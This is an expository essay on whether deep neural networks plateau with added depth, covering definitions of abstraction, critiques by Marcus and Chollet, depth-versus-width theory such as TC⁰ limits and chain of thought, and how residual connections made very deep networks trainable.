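# Plateaus in deep neural networks: limits on depth and on the level of abstraction they can learn

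## What the plateau claims say

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a stack of stages called layers. The rules inside the layers aren't written by hand. A training procedure measures the network's error on examples (the loss) and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, the weights, to reduce it. Depth is the number of layers that information passes through in sequence, from input to output, in one run.

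Researchers stack layers because they expect each one to build something more abstract from the output of the layer below. Critics use the word "plateau" for two different claims about where this fails. Some mean that beyond a certain depth, extra layers add little or no ability. Others mean that no number of layers adds the kind of abstraction people have. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the other.

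### A small network, worked through

In the standard design, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review for *Nature*, each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The most popular function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, all the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would have no benefit.

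Take a strip of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, each black (0) or white (1). The first layer checks each pair for contrast:

c₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

c₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

c₁ is 1 if the first two pixels differ and 0 if they match, and c₂ does the same for the last two. The second layer computes m = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), which is 1 only if the pixels differ in both pairs. The strip 1001 gives m = 1, while 1011 gives m = 0 because its last two pixels match.

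This network has a depth of two. Its width, the number of values each layer works on at once, is seven if the four pixels, two contrasts and m are placed side by side. The aspect ratio, width divided by depth, is 3.5.

In older designs each layer's output replaces its input. Most large modern networks use a residual connection instead, which adds the output to the input:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

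Here h(l) is the list of numbers arriving at layer l, and F is whatever that layer computes. The layer therefore only has to learn a correction. For the strip 1001 the list develops like this:

| Stage | What the layer adds | The list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input | – | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| First layer | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Second layer | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

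Adding a third layer on top whose F returns seven zeros makes the network deeper but doesn't change the answer. This is the simplest form of depth plateau, and a residual network can easily reach it because a layer that contributes nothing does no harm.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep one such list for every token (a word or a fragment of one). The list begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value. Layers can also bring in information from earlier tokens. In the common pre-LN design, F works on a rescaled copy of the stream, and layers change the stream itself only by adding to it.

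### What people hoped depth would do

Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, set out the programme for deep networks when training more than a few layers was still new. Given the pixels of an image, early layers should detect edges, later ones local shapes and then parts of objects, and the top layer a category such as MAN. The images that fit MAN differ greatly pixel by pixel, and nobody knows how to define the category directly in terms of brightness values. A network can instead reach it through intermediate concepts, which are reusable, since an edge detector that helps to find a man also helps to find many other things. Bengio thought that a network might even handle categories it had not been trained on, as new combinations of features it already had.

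Bengio also argued that a network too shallow for its task may need exponentially more units as the input grows, and that training then needs many examples to tune them all. Still, he presented the progression from edges to objects as something "we would like" a network to learn, and he granted that no one knows in advance what the right representation at each level should be.

By 2015, LeCun and colleagues were using the ladder to describe what image networks learn. In their account, the first layer typically detects edges and the second detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and further layers detect the objects. They illustrate why this matters with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a white wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common as pixels, while a Samoyed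 and a wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. A good classifier has to ignore the large differences due to pose and background and respond to the small ones between dog and wolf. The four-pixel network does the same on a smaller scale. It gives 1010 and 0101 the same m although they differ in every pixel, and it gives 1010 and 1011 different values of m although they differ in only one.

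In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing lecture, the same three researchers wrote that deep networks excel because the features in one layer combine in many different ways to make more abstract features in the next. They presented this as a belief, but noted in support that deep networks often generalize better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, so size alone cannot explain the advantage. They also conceded that systems at the time needed far more examples than people do, coped badly when conditions changed, and did best at perception and other quick judgements. Work on tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was in its infancy, and they did not expect scaling alone to fix these faults. So even the best-known advocates of depth applied their claim about layered features mainly to perception and left open whether it holds for reasoning.

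### Three meanings of "abstract"

A lot of the disagreement comes from the word "abstract", which has at least three meanings that an experimenter can use.

One kind of abstraction is invariance to detail, meaning that a representation stays the same when irrelevant things change, such as the lighting or an animal's pose. This is fairly easy to test by varying those details and checking whether the network's internal activations change.

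Another is having a reusable rule, a relation among variables that holds whatever values they take. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, illustrates this in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who has heard the definition once can say whether they have any schmisters, or whether their best friend does. Testing for such a rule means giving the network material that its training did not cover. The version researchers study most is compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts.

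Abstraction can also mean building concepts in multiple steps, which is closest to Bengio's own definition. He considers a concept more abstract when its connection to raw perception is more remote and runs through other concepts, so "opponent" is more abstract than "edge". To test for this, one would look for the intermediate concepts in earlier layers and check whether the later layers depend on them.

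A network can have some of these without the others. The four-pixel network has invariance and a modest multi-step concept, since m depends on c₁ and c₂, but it has no reusable rule. It compares pixel 1 with pixel 2 and pixel 3 with pixel 4, and it has nothing like "neighbours differ" that it could apply to pixels 2 and 3, or to a strip of six. A picture of object detectors in the upper layers of an image network therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned reusable rules.

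### The sceptics' case

Marcus based his case mostly on rules. He pointed out that "deep" refers to a network's many layers between input and output and does not guarantee conceptual depth. The representations such networks acquire, he argued, do not naturally apply to concepts like justice or democracy, and even "ball" and "opponent" can be out of reach. A widely circulated video credited DeepMind's Atari-playing system with realizing that tunnelling through the wall was the best technique in the brick-breaking game Breakout. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor to that system on slightly altered versions of the game, for instance with the paddle at a different height or a wall added in mid-screen, and it failed. Marcus concluded that such systems have no robust concept of a wall, only responses that work within a narrow set of heavily practised situations.

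Marcus saw the same pattern in language. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into passages for a question-answering test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, generalized well when test items resembled the training items but failed badly when they had to systematically recombine what they had learned. Marcus argued that deep learning picks up correlations among "flat" features, with no hierarchy among them, and has no direct way to represent one structure nested inside another.

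These experiments show that networks of the mid-2010s lacked robust rules. As Marcus reports them, none varied the number of layers, so they do not show gains that level off with depth. If the flat-features diagnosis is correct, adding layers should not help, but that prediction needs testing. Marcus also wrote before large transformer language models and qualified his criticisms with "thus far", so his examples are now dated. The argument that many layers do not guarantee abstract concepts does not depend on those examples.

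François Chollet, then at Google, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that this hides how well the system generalizes. His clearest example is chess. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program can reach the same skill without that ability, so its skill is not evidence of it. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. To measure it, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

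If deeper networks score higher on a familiar task, they may have learned more abstract representations, or they may just have learned more of the training data. If scores stop rising, the task may leave no room for improvement.

Chollet's measure of intelligence has also drawn criticism. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Recent reasoning models also come close to the maximum score on the original ARC set, according to *PotARCin* (2026). That paper examines whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it across closely related applications, since a single correct answer does not establish abstraction in the sense of a reusable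 rule.

### Four claims that people run together

It helps to separate four claims, because a person can hold any one of them and reject the rest.

The oldest claim is that very deep networks cannot be trained, and it once fit the evidence. Bengio reports that before 2006, researchers got good results with two or three levels and consistently worse ones with more, except in convolutional networks. A deeper network that ends up with higher error than a shallower one on the same training examples would support the claim. The deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers did nothing, like the third layer added to the pixel strip, so a higher error means the training method failed to find a solution that exists. A training method that works at the depth in question refutes the claim. Such methods exist for moderate depths. Bengio and colleagues credit ReLU and residual connections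 with making deep networks easy to train, and the most common member of the ResNet family of image networks has 50 layers. Defending the claim today therefore requires naming a depth and a training method.

A second claim is that, for a fixed number of parameters, adding layers helps less than adding width. The number of parameters grows roughly with depth times the square of width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation in its analysis of language models. A network with 40 layers and a width of 1,000 therefore has about as many parameters as one with 10 layers and a width of 2,000. The right experiment trains both on the same data, each with settings that suit it, and compares their losses. The claim gains support, for that number of parameters and that kind of data, if the 10-layer network's loss is lower or equal,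 and is weakened if it is higher. An improvement from adding layers to an existing network is much weaker evidence against the claim, because the larger network also has more parameters.

Trained models may also underuse their later layers. Researchers can test this by skipping or removing a layer and measuring how much the predictions worsen. The more they worsen, especially on hard inputs, the weaker the claim. Liu and colleagues also describe what the hoped-for hierarchy should look like. Simple inputs should settle in early layers, while complicated ones keep changing in later layers. A deep network's early layers should resemble those of a shallow network, with higher-level features added on top. They conclude that most layers of the language models they studied instead do similar jobs, and that their errors partly cancel out, as when many rough estimates are averaged. If they are right,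 underused layers do not prove that added depth has stopped helping, because removing any one layer may do little harm even though a deeper network still predicts better.

The most ambitious claim is that networks stop short of high-level abstraction however deep they are. If depth increases while the training data stay the same, flat scores on problems with unfamiliar rules alongside rising scores on familiar material would support the claim, while evidence that deeper networks acquire rules shallower ones miss would count against it. But a failure at 100 layers doesn't establish that 1,000 would also fail, so "however deep" needs a theorem, or at least a mechanism such as Marcus's flat features. A success could also reflect training data that already contained something very similar, as Chollet points out. Anyone making the claim also has to specify which sense of abstraction they mean,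 because there has long been good evidence of invariance in image networks.

Two other things resemble plateaus but are separate. During a single training run, the loss sometimes stops falling for a while and then drops again, while the network's depth stays the same. Progress across the whole field can also slow because data, money or computing power run short, which would affect shallow networks too. In December 2017, Chollet remarked that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. His remark, which Marcus placed at the head of his paper, is closer to the second kind because it was about the pace of progress in those fields rather than the number of layers.

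### Diminishing returns or a ceiling

Diminishing returns means that each added layer helps less than the one before, while a ceiling means that beyond some depth, more layers don't help. Many arguments for a ceiling show only diminishing returns.

Liu and colleagues split a language model's loss into parts that depend on width, depth, and the amount of training data, plus a remainder that no model can remove. Using about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla series of models, they found that the depth part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3). If that part is written as c/depth, going from 10 layers to 20 lowers the loss by 0.05c, from 20 to 40 by 0.025c, and from 40 to 80 by 0.0125c. The improvement never reaches zero, but all possible layers beyond the 80th would together lower the loss by only another 0.0125c. A developer with a limited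 budget may therefore sensibly stop adding layers even though more would still help.

Liu and colleagues mention other theories in which the depth-related part of the loss shrinks exponentially with depth. If it halved every ten layers, an 80-layer model would have less than 1% of the depth-related loss of a 10-layer model, compared with an eighth under the 1/depth rule. In practice the exponential curve would look much like a ceiling, though strictly it has none either. Both curves describe loss averaged over ordinary text. That average could keep falling while a model learned no new rules, and it would barely change if the model learned a rule that matters in only a few sentences.

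## What theory says extra layers can compute

When scores stop rising as a network gets deeper, either the extra layers could not improve the result or training failed to make use of them. Theorems about expressive power address the first possibility by describing which functions a network of a given depth and width can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting.

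With enough units, a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But it may need very many units, so the theorems compare the sizes that shallow and deep networks need for the same function.

### The tent map

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. It uses the tent map, which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1:

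T(x) = 2x if x ≤ 1/2, and T(x) = 2 − 2x if x > 1/2

The graph rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units are enough to produce it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

Below 1/2 the second term is zero, which leaves 2x. Above 1/2 the sum is 2x − 4x + 2, or 2 − 2x.

The map's output lies in the same range as its input, so a second copy of the map can be applied to the output of the first. One copy folds the interval in half, sending both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, and a second copy sends 0.6 to 0.8. Because of the fold, anything later layers do to the folded interval appears twice in the final graph, once as a mirror image. Two copies give a graph with four straight pieces, and three copies give eight. Each copy adds two units and doubles the number of pieces, so k copies make 2^k pieces with 2k units.

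A network with one hidden layer can only add its units' outputs together, and each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point. A graph with 2^k straight pieces has 2^k − 1 bends, so the network needs at least that many units to produce it.

| Copies (k) | Straight pieces | Units with k hidden layers | Minimum units with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
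| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

Telgarsky also showed that a shallow network can't get close with far fewer units. He placed 2^k evenly spaced points on the interval, with labels alternating between 0 and 1. The deep network labels all of them correctly, but a network with l layers gets at least a sixth wrong unless each layer has more than 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units. For k = 43, that threshold is 524,288 units per layer with two layers, 512 with four and 8 with ten. So even on a problem designed to favour depth, most of the reduction in units per layer comes from the first few extra layers.

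The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stronger theorem that Telgarsky published in 2016. It shows that for every whole number k, there are functions that a deep network can compute with on the order of k³ units but that shallower networks cannot approximate without exponentially many. There is therefore no depth beyond which further layers stop extending what a network of reasonable size can compute.

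### One more hidden layer

After ten copies, the tent example is so steep that moving x by about 0.001 can take the output from 0 to 1. Without relying on such a steep function, Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found an exponential gap between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two.

Their function takes a point in d-dimensional space and depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers with width proportional to d^(19/4) are enough to approximate it. The first layer approximates the squares of the d coordinates, which add up to the squared distance, and the second applies a function of one variable to that sum. Any network with one hidden layer narrower than c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d.

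The reason is that the output of a unit in the first hidden layer depends only on the point's position along one direction. In a high-dimensional space, a sum of such units needs exponentially many directions to approximate a function that varies equally in all directions. The proof covers nearly any non-linear function that a unit might use, but Eldan and Shamir measured the error over a probability distribution they constructed for the proof.

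### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the output of the layer before it. A 32-layer model therefore performs 32 rounds of computation in sequence, whether the input has 100 tokens or 100,000. A longer input only adds parallel work within each round.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether at least half the inputs are 1), and can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and the addition of long lists of numbers.

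*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The paper attributes this limit to the parallel design that makes training at massive scale possible, and predicts similar limits for other architectures with the same parallelism. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is used in practice. The limit is tighter if the number of bits is also fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a transformer, if it rounds after every addition, cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of ones.

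Working out the final arrangement of five cups after a series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum. Li and colleagues use a theorem from 1986 to show that this problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Graph connectivity, the question of whether a chain of links leads from one point in a network to another, is also probably outside TC⁰, though this is unproven too.

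Some newer results do not depend on such a conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) considers the task of applying L functions, listed in the input, one after another. A transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length, but the task is exponentially easier with L + 1 layers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that for every k, transformers with k layers and fixed precision can solve some problem that those with k − 1 layers cannot. In its experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers trained transformers needed for such problems.

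### How many layers a longer input needs

The TC⁰ limit applies to inputs of unlimited length. For an input of a given length, a transformer often needs surprisingly few layers because it can combine many steps in parallel.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task called k-hop. One hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final "a" is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" leads to that "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c".

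Every position can work out its own hop at the same time, so the task doesn't need k steps in sequence. Each position first stores where one hop leads, then reads what its destination has stored to find where two hops lead. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), which is six layers for 16 hops. They also proved that the number of layers must grow with log k unless the network is very wide. This second proof assumes a conjecture about how quickly networked computers can tell one large ring of links from two smaller ones.

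They then trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16, the most they tried. The trained models' attention patterns resembled the doubling method in the proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, applied the same idea to graph connectivity. Suppose the model has computed which points can be reached from which others in at most four links. Then j can be reached from i in at most eight links if some point k can be reached from i in at most four, and j from k in at most four. Each doubling takes two layers, and the full computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model can track cup shuffles in a similar way by merging neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then merging the pairs,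 and so on, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to do this on n symbols for every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check one symbol at a time.

By these formulas, 32 layers can handle any regular language up to 64 symbols (the paper's introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding) and connectivity for up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the connectivity limit rises to 2.1 billion points, which the paper calls practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, so depth stops being the obstacle long before 2.1 billion points. It needs about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

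Width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems. If the number of layers stays fixed and the width grows only as a polynomial in the input length, the transformer remains in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on shuffles of five items and recording the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Going by their fitted curves, a model with 6 layers and width 512 reaches that accuracy on sequences of up to about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width raises this to about 30. Using 24 layers instead, which requires roughly the same number of parameters as doubling the width, raises it to about 313.

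### Steps written out as text

A transformer can also perform more sequential steps without more layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which is known as chain of thought. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. At each step, the model looks up one gate's inputs in the original question or the tokens it has already written, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. The next step can read that result as easily as the original input, even if the gate is a thousand levels deep in the circuit.

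Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P (those ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time) if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to the overview of the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

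A few written steps don't help much, however. A chain of log₂ n binary tokens has only n possible versions, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel, so the model stays inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model can recognize every regular language if the number of steps grows in proportion to n. Fewer layers than steps are needed because a layer updates every position at once, while a written step adds a single token. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to solve k-hop, unless it is very wide.

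Many short chains of thought can't always replace one long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes connectivity problems that one long chain solves, while a majority vote over polynomially many short chains does barely better than random guessing. This result also depends on an unproven assumption about TC⁰.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffles of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. With a chain of partial results, even shallow models did well. To check whether the chain helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained others to predict the same partial results without reading them back, and those did worse. But the researchers designed the chains themselves and supplied the correct earlier steps when they measured accuracy. The experiment shows that suitable chains help, but it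 didn't test whether a model would come up with them itself.

### Where depth loses its edge over width

Theory also offers a reason for something like a depth plateau. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues analysed how strongly a transformer can relate one half of its input to the other. Their measure, the separation rank, is the smallest number of terms needed to write the output as a sum in which each term is a function of one half times a function of the other. For example, if x₁ is in one half and x₂ in the other, x₁x₂ has rank 1 and x₁ + x₂ has rank 2. A higher rank means the output captures more complicated dependencies between the halves.

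They found a threshold at

L = log₃ d

where L is the number of layers and d is the width. The 3 appears because attention uses each layer's output three times. Below the threshold, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly like 3^L and depends only weakly on width, so a shallower network would have to be enormously wider to keep up. Above it, the logarithm lies between roughly dL/2 and 2dL. Depth and width now contribute in the same way. More layers still raise the rank, and very quickly, so this is the loss of a special advantage and not a ceiling.

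It doesn't show that width is a better use of parameters than depth either. Because the number of parameters grows with depth times the square of width, the product of width and depth, dL, still rises with depth when the number of parameters is fixed. The upper and lower bounds are too far apart to determine which shape is better.

The proof also simplifies the transformer by leaving out the ReLU units, the normalization inside attention and the rescaling between layers, and the proof covers only separation rank. Levine and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that a shallower network of moderate width could exactly reproduce a deeper one above the threshold.

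Taken literally, the threshold of log₃ d is very low. It is 8.6 layers for the largest GPT-3 model, which has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers. Levine and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers to find the width at which a deeper network began to beat a shallower one of the same size. That width grew exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, but far more slowly. It tripled about every 20 layers, rather than with every layer as in the theorem. At GPT-3's width, the fitted curve puts the threshold at about 79 layers. The experiments thus support the idea that useful depth depends on width, but they don't support log₃ d as a practical limit. Some small networks also did worse when they were deeper, which the theory hadn't predicted.

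A follow-up, *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), found that the threshold also depends on how the model encodes its input. If the encoding has fewer independent dimensions than the network's width, part of the width is wasted, and depth keeps its advantage even above log₃ d.

### From theorem to practice

Impossibility results carry over to trained models better than possibility results do. If no setting of the weights solves a problem, training cannot find one, but training may also miss a setting that does exist. A model that cannot solve every case may still get most ordinary cases right, because they are short or allow shortcuts.

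The theorems also don't establish that natural data need so much depth. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's 2016 result is purely about approximation and relies on extreme oscillations. Few people would expect the difference between a dog and a wolf to involve such oscillations. If the patterns in a dataset need only ten layers, a hundred-layer network can level off on it without contradicting these proofs. The proofs do count against the claim that added layers must eventually stop helping on every problem.

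Recent theory has started to deal with training directly. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent, the standard training method, on artificial functions with a layered structure, and found that deep networks learned them from far fewer examples than shallow ones. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives what it presents as the first proof of its kind, using functions built from nested quadratic steps. Networks of any fixed depth cannot approximate these functions with moderate size and suitably bounded weights, but a network whose depth matches the nesting can learn them efficiently.

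That is close to what Bengio hoped for, since the deep network learns each level of features from the level below. But the proof uses a special procedure that trains the layers one at a time, while practitioners usually train them all together. The functions are also artificial. I think this narrows the gap in training much more than the gap in natural data.

What a network learns also depends on its training data. For example, theory shows that transformers of modest depth can express a solution to graph connectivity, but they may not learn it from every dataset. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) reviews one earlier study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

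*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves a harder limit on learning reusable rules, which begins at two layers and isn't removed by adding more. No algorithm that learns from examples can guarantee exact correctness on inputs of every length for all the rules that two-layer transformers can express, even if it knows an upper bound on the rule's size. Training may still succeed for a particular rule, but there is no general way to calculate how long the examples must be before success on them ensures success on all longer inputs.

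## Why very deep networks were hard to train, and what fixed it

A network that can represent a solution is of little use if training never finds the right weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation calculates the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies by a factor that measures how strongly the layer's output responds to its input.

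### Multiplying through the layers

In a real network these factors are matrices, and they differ from layer to layer. The difficulty already appears if each layer contributes a single number and the number is always the same:

| Factor per layer | After 20 layers | After 56 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.0027 | 0.000027 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 208 | 13,781 |

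If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9 during backpropagation, almost none of it reaches the first layers of a 100-layer network, so their weights barely change. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient explodes, and the weight updates are thousands of times too large.

Information can also fade as it moves forward through the network. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes how repeated multiplication by initially random weights washes out the features of an image, leaving later layers little to learn from.

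Researchers found two partial remedies. They chose the random starting weights so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer, and they added batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard average and spread. By 2015 these methods had largely solved the problem for networks with tens of layers, according to He, Zhang and colleagues in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), but deeper networks still did worse.

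### Worse on the training images too

Kaiming He and colleagues trained "plain" networks, which have no residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. A 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training and test images. This rules out overfitting as the cause, because an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The error of a 110-layer plain network stayed above 60%.

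The same thing happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A plain network with 18 layers misclassified 27.9% of the validation images, and one with 34 layers misclassified 28.5%. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their deep plain networks were hard to train. The networks used batch normalization, and the researchers measured healthy gradient sizes. Training for three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason to future work. A few months later, Huang and colleagues mistakenly attributed the vanishing-gradient explanation to them.

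### What the residual connection changed

If a plain layer cannot usefully change its input, it must learn to reproduce that input exactly, which is hard for a stack of non-linear functions. A residual layer outputs h + F(h), where h is its input, so it only needs the weights in F to go towards zero.

The skip connection also helps keep the gradient from vanishing. If a plain layer multiplies the gradient by a, the corresponding residual layer multiplies it by 1 + a. With a = 0.01, a hundred plain layers multiply the gradient by 10⁻²⁰⁰, while a hundred residual layers multiply it by about 2.7.

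Residual connections need no extra parameters when a layer's input and output have the same size, so He and colleagues could compare otherwise identical networks with and without them. At 18 layers, the connections sped up training but made almost no difference to the final error on ImageNet. At 34 layers, they cut the error from 28.5% to 25.0%. The error of deeper residual networks was 22.9% at 50 layers, 21.8% at 101 and 21.4% at 152. Going from 50 to 101 layers lowered the error by 1.1 percentage points, and going from 101 to 152 lowered it by 0.3.

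On CIFAR-10 they went much deeper:

| Layers in the residual network | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty, reaching an error below 0.1% on the training images, but it did worse than the 110-layer network on the test images. Kaiming He and colleagues blamed overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters is a lot for 50,000 small images. They had not used the stronger methods against overfitting that other groups relied on at the time.

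### Did residual networks use all that depth?

Huang and colleagues soon showed that 1,202 layers could help after all. Their method, stochastic depth, randomly shortens the network for each small batch of training images. It switches off some of the residual blocks (here, pairs of layers with a residual connection around them) and leaves only the connection. It switches off later blocks more often, up to half the time for the last one. A 110-layer network trains with an average of about 40 of its 54 blocks and uses all 54 at test time.

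Stochastic depth reduced the 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, and a 1,202-layer network trained with it reached 4.91%. The earlier drop in accuracy at 1,202 layers therefore did not mark a limit on useful depth. But using eleven times as many layers lowered the error by only a third of a percentage point, and stochastic depth did not improve results on ImageNet (21.98% error, against 21.78% without it).

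A network that trains well with a quarter of its blocks missing can't depend heavily on any one of them. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained this by counting paths. At every block, information can go through the block or around it, so three blocks give eight paths and 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴. For the gradient the count follows from multiplying out the factors:

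(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃) = 1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃

Each term is one path. If the a's are small, the long paths contribute little because they multiply many small numbers together.

Veit and colleagues tested this on a trained 110-layer network by deleting one block at a time. The error hardly changed unless the deleted block was one of the few that shrink the image. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. They also measured the gradient along individual paths and found that it fell exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers).

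They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that training rarely included long paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. They concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by providing short paths, and that the gradient still vanishes over the full depth.

The 23 blocks changed with every batch, so all 54 were trained. The result therefore doesn't show that a 23-block network is just as good. In He and colleagues' experiments, a residual network with 44 layers, roughly the length of 23 blocks, had an error of 7.17%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110 layers. The extra blocks therefore helped, even if no long chain of them was essential.

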